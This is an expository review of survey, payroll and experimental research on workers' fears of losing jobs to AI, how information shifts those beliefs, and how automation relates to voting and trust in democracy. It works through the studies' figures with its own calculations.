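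Economists' forecasts would change only modestly if they thought rapid AI progress much more likely. If they raised the probability of the rapid scenario from 14% to 50% and kept their conditional forecasts the same, expected growth up to 2029 would rise from 2.5% to about 2.8%, by the weighted average used above. By a similar calculation, expected participation in 2050 would fall from 58.3% to about 56.9%. When Murphy's panel answered similar questions in February 2026, its members thought rapid progress more likely than the main survey's respondents did, but their economic forecasts were much the same.

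*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 2022 predictions by 169 superforecasters and subject experts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall and did much better than educated members of the public. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters especially. This is a reason to expect more surprises from AI.

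Forecasts for 2025 were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for a very hard mathematics test was 40%, close to the actual score of 40.7%. Forecasters underestimated scores by about 13 points on a computer-use test and 20 points on a cybersecurity test.

These results concern what AI can do, not its effects on employment. Economists disagree most about those effects, and none of the four groups has a comparable record of forecasting them. The best-known automation estimates of the 2010s are little help because they were not forecasts of job losses. The first of the new economic forecasts can be checked in 2030.

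## Studies matching workers' fears to their jobs' exposure to AI

Workers whose jobs AI can do are slightly more afraid of losing their jobs than other workers are. Layoffs in those jobs have not measurably increased, and the average risk that American workers report is much higher than any rate of job loss in the records. A programmer may therefore be right that AI threatens her job more than a plumber's and still overestimate her own risk several times over.

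### How likely workers think job loss is

The most detailed evidence comes from Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*. They surveyed 25,146 people in the United States in six quarterly waves from December 2024 to March 2026, including about 7,500 who used generative AI at work. On average, workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%. The average was 25% among those who used AI at work and 18% among those who did not.

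This question went to everyone only in the March 2026 wave. It was missing from the first wave, and in the four in between it went only to people who used AI at work, so the survey can't show whether fear is rising across the workforce. The survey also ended early for people who had never heard of generative AI, who are presumably less afraid of it.

Workers' estimates varied widely around the average. Among those who did not use AI at work, 53% put their risk below 5%, compared with 40% of those who used it. About half of all workers therefore think their job is nearly safe, and a worried minority raises the average. One user in ten put the risk above 50%. If that tenth averaged 75%, they would account for 7.5 points of the users' 25% average.

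SHRM, an American association of personnel managers, found a similar spread in 2025. It asked workers how likely their employer was to eliminate their job within five years because generative AI had made it obsolete. Its analysis covers 9,146 people in the 46 occupations with at least 100 respondents each. Of these, 39% answered 0%, and a clear majority answered 10% or less. The sample is not representative of American workers, but the answers also suggest that the typical worker expects a risk well below 20%.

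### Whether the most exposed are the most afraid

Hartley and colleagues ranked occupations by potential exposure, using the Eloundou ratings of how much of the work a language model could speed up. Workers in the more exposed half put their risk at 21% on average, compared with 16% in the less exposed half. Gallup's surveys also find more fear among workers in more exposed occupations, and Makridis reports that the gap began to widen in the first quarter of 2026.

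Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) found the same pattern using observed exposure. For the study, 80,508 Claude users described their hopes and fears about AI in their own words. Claude inferred many of their occupations and judged whether they had said AI was already replacing their role or soon would. The share who said so rose by 1.3 percentage points for every ten-point increase in exposure. People in the most exposed quarter mentioned the threat three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter.

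The large number of respondents makes this evidence look stronger than it is. They were volunteers with personal Claude accounts, and nobody asked them directly about their occupation or their risk of losing work to AI. The measure of exposure is also based largely on how people use Claude. Programmers may have mentioned the threat to their jobs more often partly because they use Claude for most of their work and had more to say about it.

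Workers seem to respond more to what people already use AI for than to what it could do. Anthropic puts the potential exposure of computer and mathematical work at 94% of tasks and that of office and administrative work at 90%, so office staff should be almost as afraid as programmers if potential exposure drove fear. But in SHRM's survey, four of the five occupations with a median estimate of at least 20% for generative AI were in computing or mathematics. SHRM says workers' estimates closely match its own measure of each occupation's risk, but that measure relies mainly on other answers from the same survey, so it is not an independent check.

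Workers' fears do not always match their jobs' exposure to AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of household heads. In December 2025, 21% of those working in leisure services were worried about losing their job to AI, compared with 15% in business services and 2% in education. Exposure can hardly be the main reason leisure workers were more worried, since chatbots can do little of the work in a hotel or restaurant. However, the whole survey had only about 1,300 respondents, so the figure for any one industry is imprecise.

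### What workers knew before ChatGPT

In spring 2022, many German workers knew little about how much of their work machines could do. *Automatability of Occupations, Workers’ Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train* (Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner, 2023) asked 3,012 employed people what percentage of the core tasks in their occupation could be automated. It compared their answers with ratings from Germany's public employment research institute, whose experts had judged whether each task could be automated with 2019 technology.

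About 68% of respondents gave a number more than five points too low, 21% gave one more than five points too high, and 11% were within five points. In occupations where machines could do less than half of the tasks, the median answer was 20% and the median rating 25%. In the other occupations, the median answer was 30% and the median rating 75%. The correlation between answers and ratings was only 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

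These workers were wrong only if the experts' ratings were accurate. The experts rated the work of administrative employees and of people who clean machines and containers as 100% automatable, yet employers still pay people to do both. The ratings also give every core task equal weight, however long it takes. Some of the gap may therefore exist because workers knew their jobs better than the experts did.

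For *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (2023), Golin and Rauh surveyed 4,284 people aged 24 to 54 in the United States in March and April 2022. They asked respondents how likely they were, within ten years, to lose their job or fail to find one because of automation, robots and AI. The average answer was 35%. It was highest among workers in food preparation and serving, at 47%, followed by those in production and transport. It was just above 20% in social services and in protective services such as policing. People who had not finished high school put their risk at 56%, and college graduates put theirs at 32%.

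Since then, fear has spread to office workers. In *What is Work For?* (2026), 40% of white-collar workers were worried about AI replacing them, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. This is some of the best evidence that beliefs respond to technology, because generative AI does more office work than the machines of the 2010s did. But the change began before ChatGPT. Golin and Rauh had already found that fear was highest among information and communication workers when comparing industries, and among young people with very high pay when comparing earnings groups.

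It is less clear that workers now judge their exposure more accurately than the Germans did. If individual answers in the survey by Hartley and colleagues have a standard deviation of 25 points, a five-point gap between two equal halves of the workforce implies a correlation of about:

(5 × 0.5) ÷ 25 = 0.1

That is lower than the German correlation of 0.2. The two surveys asked different questions, and a worker can think that AI could do most of her tasks without expecting to lose her job. Still, exposure explains very little of the variation in workers' fears in either survey.

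### Do people learn fear from using AI?

Hartley and colleagues argue that seeing what AI can do makes workers afraid. Among people who use AI at work, an extra ten hours of use a week goes with a 3.2-point higher estimate of the risk. The comparison is between people in the same broad occupational group and of similar age, sex, race and education.

Workers' fears also vary with the tasks they use AI for. Hartley and colleagues divided AI users into a more fearful group, whose estimates were above the median, and a less fearful group, whose estimates were below it. The less fearful were more likely to use AI for writing (48.5% against 33.9%), while the more fearful were more likely to use it for programming (16.9% against 12.8%) and designing technology (18.9% against 12.9%). Hartley and colleagues suggest that for most people writing is a side task that AI helps them finish, whereas programmers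 see AI doing the core of their job.

Lawyers and programmers fit this account. Software developers who use AI at work put their risk at 26% on average, and lawyers, who often use it for writing, at 11%. But fearful workers were also more likely to use AI for speaking and for maintaining equipment, which are not obvious cases of a chatbot taking over core work. Fear and heavy use may also have a common cause, such as a firm's plan to cut staff. The firm may push workers to use AI, and they may be afraid because they have noticed the plan.

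Gallup's data deal with part of this problem because its panel surveys the same workers repeatedly. Makridis could therefore compare each worker's answers over time, which removes the influence of lasting traits such as a gloomy temperament. The link between frequent AI use and fear was 6.8 points weaker among workers who felt highly respected, and 11.1 points weaker among those who felt their organisation cared about their wellbeing. Among people who rarely used AI, management made little difference to fear.

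Good managers may simply reassure people. Or workers may correctly infer from good treatment that their jobs are safer, because a firm that plans to keep its staff has more reason to look after them. These explanations are hard to tell apart using Gallup's data.

Fear of losing a job can do harm even if no layoff follows. Makridis found that when workers began to think they were at least somewhat likely to lose their jobs, they became less engaged and more burnt out, and the share actively looking for another job rose by 4.1 percentage points.

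Two surveys disagree about whether people who gain most from AI are more afraid. The Boston Fed asked workers who had some contact with AI whether they agreed that it made them feel more productive. It estimated how likely each group was to worry about losing their job, allowing for differences in income, industry, age and education. The estimated probability was 6.4% for those who strongly disagreed, 21.2% for those who neither agreed nor disagreed, and 6.1% for those who strongly agreed. Its researchers think that the middle group use AI for some tasks without benefiting much, and so feel that they are falling behind.

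Anthropic found roughly the opposite, a U-shaped relationship between how much AI had sped users up and how worried they were. Users whom AI had slowed down were relatively worried. They included artists and writers who found it no help in their own work but expected it to make work harder to find. Among everyone else, worry increased with the speed-up.

Part of the disagreement may come from the difference between speed and productivity. An accountant who now finishes a two-hour task in 15 minutes is clearly faster, but how productive and secure she feels probably depends on whether her employer has other work for her. The Boston Fed's most productive group was also only 6% of the workers it analysed, probably fewer than 80 people. Neither pattern is well enough established to show how fear will change as AI improves.

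### Layoffs and vacancies in exposed occupations

Hartley and colleagues also looked for the job losses that workers fear. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much an outcome changed in different groups after an event, in this case the release of ChatGPT. Suppose that 1.0% of programmers and 1.3% of cleaners became unemployed each month before the release, and 1.4% and 1.5% afterwards. The effect attributed to AI is the programmers' increase minus the cleaners':

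(1.4 − 1.0) − (1.5 − 1.3) = 0.2 percentage points

This comparison treats the cleaners' increase as what would have happened to programmers without AI, which is reasonable only if the two rates would otherwise have moved in parallel. Hartley and colleagues checked this for layoffs and found no sign that more and less exposed occupations had been diverging before ChatGPT's release.

The analysis covers 85 groups of occupations with different degrees of exposure to AI. Hartley and colleagues used each group's exposure to predict adoption, the share of its workers who use AI. They did not use actual adoption because struggling firms may turn to AI to save money, which would make AI appear to have caused losses that had other causes.

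For every ten points of predicted adoption, job advertisements fell by 2.7% relative to other occupations and the share of workers moving from a job into unemployment each month rose by 0.14 percentage points, but neither result is statistically distinguishable from zero. The margins of error rule out a relative fall in advertisements of more than about 8% and a rise in that monthly share of more than about 0.37 points.

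These limits rule out a collapse of exposed occupations but not substantial harm. The usual flow into unemployment is about 1.1% of workers a month, so a rise of 0.37 points would increase it by a third. Over two years, it would add up to:

0.37 × 24 ≈ 9 extra job losses per 100 workers

Workers in the more exposed half put their risk only five points higher than the others did. If the two halves differ by about ten points in predicted adoption, the layoff data can't rule out that this extra fear is justified. The central estimate, 0.14 points a month, would mean about three more job losses per 100 workers over two years.

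The method would also miss job losses if AI eliminated the same share of jobs in every occupation, because it only measures differences between occupations. The estimates average over the whole period since ChatGPT's release, including months when few people used AI at work. The data on job advertisements end in February 2025 and those on layoffs in November 2025, before the AI agents of 2026.

Hartley and colleagues got a different result in one check, which replaced the Eloundou ratings with Anthropic's observed exposure. Advertisements fell by a statistically significant amount, about 11% for every ten points of predicted adoption. They give this result little weight because a measure that depends on actual use has the problem they were trying to avoid. That is a fair reason for caution, but their conclusion that the findings hold with an alternative measure is true for layoffs and not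 for advertisements.

### Whether the size of the fear is right

Fears also differ in size from one survey to another, and the differences don't follow the length of time in the question:

| Survey | Date | Period asked about | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golin and Rauh | Spring 2022 | Ten years | Average risk of 35% |
| SHRM | 2025 | Five years | Most put the risk at 10% or less |
| Boston Fed | December 2025 | None given | 10% are worried, up from 5% a year earlier |
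| Makridis | Early 2026 | Five years | About 19% think job loss very or somewhat likely |
| Hartley and colleagues | March 2026 | Two years | Average risk of 20% |

Hartley and colleagues compare their 20% with job loss from all causes. In 2024, American workers expected on average a 13% chance of losing their job for any reason within a year, and the actual rate was about 16%. Workers therefore judged their overall risk quite well and, if anything, were slightly optimistic.

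Hartley and colleagues conclude that 20% slightly exceeds the two-year rate of job loss from all causes, but the rates they report are for one year. If everyone faced a 16% risk each year, the risk over two years would be:

1 − 0.84² ≈ 29%

The true two-year rate is probably lower than 29%, because some people lose several jobs in a row. Even so, workers appear to expect job losses from AI alone to equal at least about two-thirds of the usual total. People may give a higher number when a question names one much-discussed cause than when it asks about job loss in general.

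The 20% average looks far too high so far. One-fifth of about 163 million workers is roughly 33 million people. If the losses came at an even pace, about 11 million of them would have lost their jobs to AI in the eight months from March to November 2026. US employers lay off or discharge about 1.6 million people a month for all reasons, or about 13 million in eight months, so AI would have to have caused most of those layoffs and discharges.

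Workers who have lost jobs rarely blame AI. Revell (2026), in *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off*, cites Gallup data in which only 1% of laid-off workers gave AI or automation as the main reason. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) reports a poll of 1,250 employed adults in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. That poll leaves out people who lost a job and have not found another. Workers may also not know why they were let go, particularly when the employer calls it a restructuring. Even if the true share were three times as high, about 9% of workers would have lost a job to AI in about three years, less than half of what workers expect in two.

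The forecast could still come true, since it runs until March 2028 and the losses might come late. Hartley and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether workers are foreseeing real losses or misjudging what their experience with AI means. They base their title finding, that the fears have not come true, on comparing a forecast made in 2026 with records that end in 2025. The half of workers who put their risk below 5% may well be right.

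### Whether the data on young workers justify the fear

Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) analysed ADP's payroll records and found harm that does not appear in layoff data. The 19% shortfall in young people's employment in exposed occupations is only coincidentally close to the 20% risk that workers report. The shortfall compares employment growth in two groups of young people over three and a half years, whereas the reported risk is the chance that a worker of any age will lose a job within two years.

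The ADP findings mostly don't support the fear of losing one's job to AI that these surveys measure. The employment shortfall comes from reduced hiring, and there is no comparable shortfall among experienced workers.

They do support a fear of not finding work. Golin and Rauh's question included that possibility, but most later questions ask only about losing a job. In *Concern about finding a job is spiking*, Brown and Rothschild (2026) report a sharp rise in Americans' concern that people who want work can't find it, based on a survey of 5,062 adults that ended in early October. That concern matches changes in the job market more closely than a fear of losing a job does, though people may have reasons for it other than AI.

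The finding that job advertisements did not fall significantly is only weak evidence against this. The advertisements cover all levels of experience, so a drop in openings for beginners might not show up in the total, and the gap in ADP's records has widened since the advertisement data ended. It may also matter that the ADP study found its clearest link to lower employment in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks. Observed exposure, the measure that showed a fall in advertisements, draws on similar data.

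Young people's fears match this pattern. In Anthropic's survey, early-career workers were much more likely than senior workers to say that AI threatened their job. But young people were already more worried before ChatGPT could have affected hiring. In 2022, Golin and Rauh found that 24–28-year-olds put their risk at 41%, compared with 32% among the oldest workers. Young people may be right to worry more, even if their greater worry didn't originally come from AI's effects on the job market.

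## Experiments on what changes beliefs about AI and jobs

Facts can make people either more or less worried about automation. In experiments, people became less afraid of rising unemployment after reading that robots had not reduced total hours of work, but more worried about their own future after learning how many of their tasks machines could do. Most of these effects are small, and there is little evidence that they last.

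Nearly all of this evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people to groups that see different information. The random assignment lets them attribute a clear difference in the groups' later answers to the information.

### What people know about robots and AI

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). They began with factual questions and paid a small bonus for correct answers. Only about 12% of respondents guessed the number of industrial robots per 1,000 workers in their country to within five, and most guessed too high. Another question asked whether language models such as ChatGPT work by prediction, by a predefined set of rules, or through a form of intelligence that replicates the human brain. Just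 24% correctly chose prediction. Random guessing would have produced about 33%, which suggests that many people held a mistaken belief rather than guessing.

Sixty-six percent of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 24% expected an increase. But only 37% were pessimistic when they described in their own words how automation and AI are affecting the number, quality and pay of jobs. Another 29% said they didn't know or wrote something unclear, 23% gave a balanced answer and 11% gave an optimistic one. Some people who choose "fewer jobs" in a poll may therefore not have thought much about the question.

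These totals don't show that people are pessimistic because they know so little, since they don't show whether the people who got the facts wrong were the pessimists. There is also no obvious reason to expect that they were. Someone who thinks robots are already everywhere, and sees that most people still have jobs, has a reason to worry less.

### Statements by a fictional politician

Battiston and colleagues then randomly assigned people to read one of three statements by a fictional politician, or no statement. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote AI. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. In the balanced version, the politician described the future as uncertain and promised both to promote AI and to protect workers.

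Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, and 45% were willing to sign one of three Change.org petitions, which matched the three statements. The table shows how each statement changed people's answers, in percentage points.

| Answer | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians should intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses as an argument | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
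| Uses a pro-market argument | +8.3 | +2.9 | no clear effect |
| Willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | no clear effect |

The researchers conclude that politicizing AI makes people less willing to act. The optimistic and balanced statements had this effect, but the pessimistic one, which an anti-AI campaign would presumably use, did not. Willingness to sign is also a weak measure of action. About 43% of all respondents said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% did so on the website.

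The results varied more between countries than the researchers suggest. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy and 6.3 in the United States, but by only 2.7 in Germany, too little to distinguish from zero. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce a difference as large as the one between Italy and Germany.

This experiment shows more about what people want from politicians than about what they expect from AI. Before people read the statements, the researchers asked them how AI would affect employment, but did not repeat the question straight afterwards. Later in the survey, they asked people how likely they were to lose their own job to technology within five years, and the answers did not differ significantly between the groups. People can apparently become more supportive of government action without becoming more worried about losing their own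 jobs.

The statements mostly affected people who already held the opposite view. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists, and the pessimistic statement increased mentions of job losses mainly among optimists. People who knew little about AI were not measurably easier to sway than others.

Rhetoric about fairness may work differently from rhetoric about jobs. In a 2021 experiment summarized by Lergetporer and colleagues, Jeffrey found that presenting automation as a source of unfair disruption can increase support for redistribution. In the three-country experiment, by contrast, support for redistribution rose slightly whichever statement people read, even the optimistic one. This suggests that the rise came from being reminded of the subject rather than from the politician's message.

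### Evidence that robots did not reduce total work

*The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2024) tested whether research findings could reduce people's pessimism about the job market. In early 2019, the study surveyed 5,147 people aged 18 to 55 in the United States and Germany who were working or looking for work. More than half expected digital technology to increase unemployment, and only about 10% expected it to reduce unemployment.

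One group read that new technology "does not necessarily lead to a decline in employment". The text cited Graetz and Michaels' finding that robots had not reduced total hours worked. Readers' concern about rising unemployment fell by 0.15 standard deviations compared with a group that read nothing. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would reduce the share of people expecting higher unemployment from 55% to about 49%. The effect came from people who had been pessimistic or neutral about technology, while optimists didn't change their minds about unemployment.

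People's fear for their own jobs hardly changed, and neither, on average, did their support for government help, their willingness to train or the amount they gave to charity from a possible lottery prize. But the effect on support for government help differed between groups. After reading the text, optimists wanted less help, neutral people wanted slightly more, and pessimists wanted as much as before even though their fears had eased. Arntz and colleagues suggest that some people ask for more help once a problem looks small enough for a government to solve.

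Another group read that robots had shifted work from less qualified to more qualified people. This information had little effect, probably because around 90% of respondents already expected automation to affect social groups unequally, which is close to what the research finds.

The researchers conclude that people were more pessimistic about employment than most of the evidence justified. That conclusion needs some caution because Graetz and Michaels' result could not rule out a modest loss of jobs, and Acemoglu and Restrepo did find losses in the United States. The survey also asked about the future, which past research on robots can't settle, and it took place more than three years before ChatGPT's release. So people who weren't persuaded by the text weren't necessarily ignoring the facts.

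### Learning about one's own occupation

Information about people's own work had the opposite effect on worry. In their 2022 survey of German workers, Lergetporer and colleagues told a randomly chosen group the share of their occupation's core tasks that machines could already do, according to expert ratings, and then asked all respondents about their own jobs.

Workers who received no information thought on average that machines could do 27% of their core tasks, about 25 points below the experts' rating for their occupations. The information narrowed this gap by 7 points. Economists often describe such changes with a simple learning rule:

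new belief = old belief + learning rate × (information − old belief)

Here the learning rate is about 7.0 ÷ 25.3 ≈ 0.28, so people moved a little over a quarter of the way towards the experts. They may have had good reason not to move further, because the ratings describe whole occupations and may be wrong.

The information increased an index of worries about work by about 0.1 standard deviations. Among workers in occupations where machines could do at least half of the tasks, it raised the stated chance of taking a substantial training course within two years from 37.6% to about 42%, and that of retraining for another occupation by 5.2 percentage points. Workers in less automatable occupations showed no clear change in either.

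The information did not change other answers. About 62% of uninformed workers supported compulsory training for people whose occupations are affected by technological change, and informed workers were no more likely to support it. The information also did not lead people to choose less automatable occupations for retraining. When the researchers offered details of courses and funding at the end of the survey, informed workers were no more likely than others to accept, so some of the increased interest in training may not have led people to train.

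Golin and Rauh found a different pattern when they told people how likely they were to lose their job. *Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) reports that this information increased support for redistribution but had limited effects on plans to retrain. One possible reason is that people who learn what share of their tasks could be automated expect their job to change, which makes training useful, while people who learn their risk of losing the job expect to need income. The surveys also asked about different policies, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

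In *What If You See It?* (2025), Massimo Anelli and three co-authors showed workers videos of language models doing the most frequent core task of their occupation. Battiston and colleagues report that the videos affected support for policies that restrict technology, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not support for traditional redistribution.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The Adoption of ChatGPT*, surveyed 100,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations. Telling them how experts assessed ChatGPT changed their beliefs but otherwise had limited impact.

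### How employers respond to the same ratings

In an experiment with employers, Brüll and colleagues surveyed 1,736 German tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025. Most were self-employed, and many had small practices. The advisers first estimated how much of the work in four tax occupations could be done by machines. Randomly chosen groups then saw their estimates next to experts' ratings from the database that Lergetporer and colleagues had used with workers.

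The experts put the automatable share at 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisers and 57% for auditors. Nearly all the advisers (99%) gave a lower figure for clerks, but that means little because no estimate could exceed 100%. The estimates for auditors are more informative, and 89% of those were also below the experts' figure.

Advisers who saw all four ratings raised their estimates by about 13 points for clerks and nine for auditors. They also became more optimistic about their businesses. A change in beliefs of this size raised expected profit growth by 2.6 percentage points but expected wage growth by only 0.3. The share planning further staff training rose by about 5 points from 76%, and the share who saw automation as an opportunity rose by a similar amount from 72%.

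Firms' plans to hire and dismiss staff did not change measurably. Their job advertisements, which are stronger evidence than stated plans, showed no change either. When the researchers asked why firms still hire clerks whose tasks are supposedly fully automatable, many advisers replied that clients want personal explanations and confidentiality.

The same kind of information therefore made workers more worried and employers more hopeful. Both reactions could be reasonable if firms keep most of the gains. But German tax advice is unusual. The law fixes fees for many services, so a faster firm earns more by serving more clients, and in 2023 there were more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk. An employer with plenty of applicants and no extra customers might cut staff instead. Even among the tax advisers, regular AI users planned less hiring as well as fewer dismissals after seeing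 the ratings.

### Politics, values and the news

People's expectations for the country and for themselves seem to have different sources. In the 2019 survey by Arntz and colleagues, expecting higher unemployment was only very weakly correlated with fearing for one's own job (below 0.1). Fear for one's own job depended on the job itself and on past unemployment. For example, workers with routine tasks were more afraid, especially in the United States. These characteristics were weak predictors of whether people expected unemployment to rise.

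Politics mattered more for expectations about society, at least in the United States. Americans on the left were more worried than those on the right about unemployment (by 0.2 standard deviations) and inequality (by 0.5), even when the researchers compared people with similar jobs and backgrounds. In Germany, left-right ideology made little difference, but people who distrusted the government or the market economy were more worried about inequality.

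Anxiety about AI also varies with what people want from work. *What is Work For?* divides 6,224 respondents into four groups by their work values. Those who treat work mainly as a transaction were the most anxious about AI's effects on society. Those who value status were very worried about their own jobs but less worried about society. General pessimism may also contribute to anxiety. *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, from the American think tank EIG, reports that people's use of AI was the strongest single predictor of anxiety about it, but that a group of pessimistic beliefs together explained more of the variation.

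These experiments provide little causal evidence about news coverage, though it is a plausible source of people's beliefs. Arntz and colleagues cite research by Kregel and co-authors, who found that most news about robotic process automation (software that does routine office work) was negative. Arntz and colleagues argue that people would not have reacted to evidence of stable employment if they had often heard it before, so either public debate must be one-sided or people must choose one-sided sources.

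That argument is plausible but indirect. The researchers randomly assigned their own text, not news stories, so the experiment can't show that reading the news had made anyone pessimistic. People who already fear automation may read more about it, and editors may print what worried readers want.

None of these experiments randomly varied whether people heard about AI-attributed layoffs either, so they can't show how much such announcements add to people's fears. Pollsters could get some evidence by comparing the answers of people they happened to interview just before and just after a large, unexpected announcement.

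Leading politicians were probably not the main source of pessimism in 2024. Battiston and colleagues found that AI and automation did not feature prominently in party leaders' Facebook posts since 2020 or in the main parties' most recent election programmes in the three countries they studied.

### Whether better-informed people worry less

The claim that people are pessimistic only because they are uninformed fits the 2019 experiment on total employment. It doesn't fit the German experiment on workers' own occupations, where uninformed workers worried too little, judged by the experts' ratings. Which group seems uninformed depends on which facts researchers choose to provide.

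Using AI doesn't reliably ease people's fears about their jobs. In Gallup's data, Makridis found that frequent users were more likely than occasional users to fear losing their jobs.

Whether experts are more optimistic than the public about jobs seems to depend on their field. The AI experts in Pew's 2024 survey were much less likely than the public to expect fewer jobs, while the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave long-term forecasts close to the public's. Experts also differ from other people in income and job security, so their optimism may not come from knowledge alone.

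People can also be well informed about what machines can do and still worry about losing their jobs. In the 2019 survey, fewer than 10% of respondents thought that machines could replace at least 70% of their tasks within ten years, which is close to researchers' estimates. Yet more than a quarter were at least somewhat concerned about losing their jobs to automation within five years. They may be unsure how employers would use the machines or whether they could find another job, and facts about technology would not resolve those doubts.

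Economic knowledge might have a different effect from knowledge of AI. Bottan and Preuss registered an experiment in June 2026 to test whether economic literacy affects people's beliefs about AI, jobs and inequality (*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, 2026).

### How long the effects last

Battiston and colleagues resurveyed 2,991 participants about two months after the main survey. The politician's statements no longer detectably affected demand for intervention or support for particular policies. If the four groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on a difference between two of them was roughly five points. An effect of two or three points could therefore have persisted undetected, but the full 6.7-point effect of the pessimistic statement probably did not persist.

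The effects of facts may last longer than those of political rhetoric, but the evidence is unclear. Arntz and colleagues re-surveyed 2,225 of their American respondents after four weeks. People who had read about stable employment had not returned to their earlier level of concern. But something else seems to have influenced the comparison group in the meantime, so the researchers could not tell whether the text still had an effect. Changes in concern about inequality had at least partly faded.

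The outside influence may have been television. The paper cites a response to comedian John Oliver's segment on jobs and automation, published in early March 2019, around the time of the survey. If the segment did change people's views, that would be a small sign of media influence, but nobody can measure the effect without knowing who watched it.

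## Automation, voting and trust in democracy

Industrial robots probably moved some votes towards Donald Trump in the United States and towards radical-right parties in western Europe. Many of the voters drawn to those parties seem to have kept their jobs but feared losing social status. The belief that AI replaces workers may itself do some political harm. In two experiments, people who read that AI would replace workers reported less trust in democracy than people who read that it would create jobs. So far, there is little sign that AI has changed how people vote.

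### Robots and the 2016 US election

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, compared 3,108 US counties to find out whether robots had helped Trump win the presidency. They measured exposure to robots much as Acemoglu and Restrepo had done in their research on jobs. For each commuting zone, they combined the mix of local industries in 2011 with the number of robots each industry added nationally by 2015:

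exposure = sum over industries of (local share of jobs × national rise in robots per thousand workers)

A zone would score 0.8, about the average, if a tenth of its workers were in an industry that added eight robots per thousand workers and the rest were in industries that added none.

The Republican share of the two-party vote rose by 5.9 percentage points in the average county between 2012 and 2016. It rose more in exposed counties, but how much more depends on what the comparison holds constant. Each row of the table keeps the adjustments from the rows above it and adds to them.

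| What the comparison adjusts for | Extra points for Trump per unit of exposure |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 |
| Population, unemployment, whether the area is metropolitan | 1.5 |
| Age, sex, ethnicity, education, share of residents born abroad | 1.0 |
| Share of jobs in manufacturing and construction | 1.2 |
| Chinese imports, routine jobs, jobs that could move abroad | 1.2 |
| State | 0.5 |

Adjusting for trade hardly changed the estimate, so the link with robots doesn't simply reflect competition from China. Comparing only counties in the same state more than halved the estimate. By that smaller estimate, a county at the 75th percentile of exposure to robots swung about 0.4 points further to Trump than a county at the 25th percentile.

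Local problems could still have affected both robot adoption and votes. Frey and colleagues therefore replaced each zone's 2011 industries with those it had in 1980, which events in the 2010s could not have affected, and the estimate rose to 1.3 points. But if something else hurt the robot-buying industries nationwide in the 2010s, the estimate would still include the effect on votes. To rule that out, they also used robot adoption in Europe, as Acemoglu and Restrepo had. In the fullest comparison, European adoption predicted American exposure so poorly that the estimate, 6.8 points plus or minus 12, was too imprecise to be useful.

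The best-known finding is that Hillary Clinton would have won if the increase in robot exposure before the election had been 95% smaller. Frey and colleagues calculated that she would have carried Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and the Electoral College by 278 to 260. However, she would have won Pennsylvania by only 0.01% of the vote, or a few hundred ballots, and would have lost the election without it. With the estimate of 0.5 points instead of 1.3, she would have gained only Michigan and Trump would still have won. Trump took each of these states by less than one percentage point, so many other small influences could also have decided the election.

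County results also can't show who changed their vote. A laid-off welder may have switched to Trump, or his neighbours may have. The results don't show that voters were thinking about robots, either. Trump barely mentioned technology and promised to bring back factory and mining jobs. In a 2014 survey of Americans without work, cited by Frey and colleagues, 35% said being replaced by technology was a reason they weren't working, and 32% said jobs going overseas was a reason. According to IFOW, a British institute for research on the future of work, a 2022 review by Aina Gallego and Thomas Kurer warned that voters may blame the wrong cause for economic change. Automation can therefore affect an election even if few voters believe it threatens them.

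### Individual voters in western Europe

Comparisons between places also overlook the winners and losers within each place. A robot may put one worker in a town out of a job and raise another's pay. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) therefore estimated each voter's own exposure, using data from 13 countries from 1999 to 2015. Radical-right parties generally combine nationalism and opposition to immigration with hostility to established politicians.

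Their measure has three ingredients:

exposure = (probability of each occupation × how automatable it is, added up) × pace of robot adoption in the country

The probabilities are how likely someone with the voter's characteristics, such as education, would have been to do each kind of work before robots spread. Suppose a man had an even chance of factory work that scores 0.8 for automatability or driving work that scores 0.4. His average is 0.6, which is given more weight in a country that is buying robots quickly. Using voters' current jobs could mislead, because a welder who lost his job to a robot may now be a security guard and would look unaffected.

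People more exposed to automation were more likely to support the radical right, even after the researchers adjusted for hostility to immigrants, traditional values, feeling that one's status was under threat, and globalisation. This is a demanding test, and it may hide part of the effect. If being harmed by automation makes someone more hostile to immigrants, adjusting for that hostility removes some of automation's effect. But the exposure measure is based on personal characteristics, so it can't perfectly separate the effect of automation from the other reasons that education and age predict radical-right voting.

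In an earlier version of the study, Anelli and his colleagues looked at attitudes closer to social cohesion. People more exposed to robots were less satisfied with the government and with democracy, and felt less able to influence politics. The researchers used the pace of robot adoption in other countries to reduce the risk that national events explained the results.

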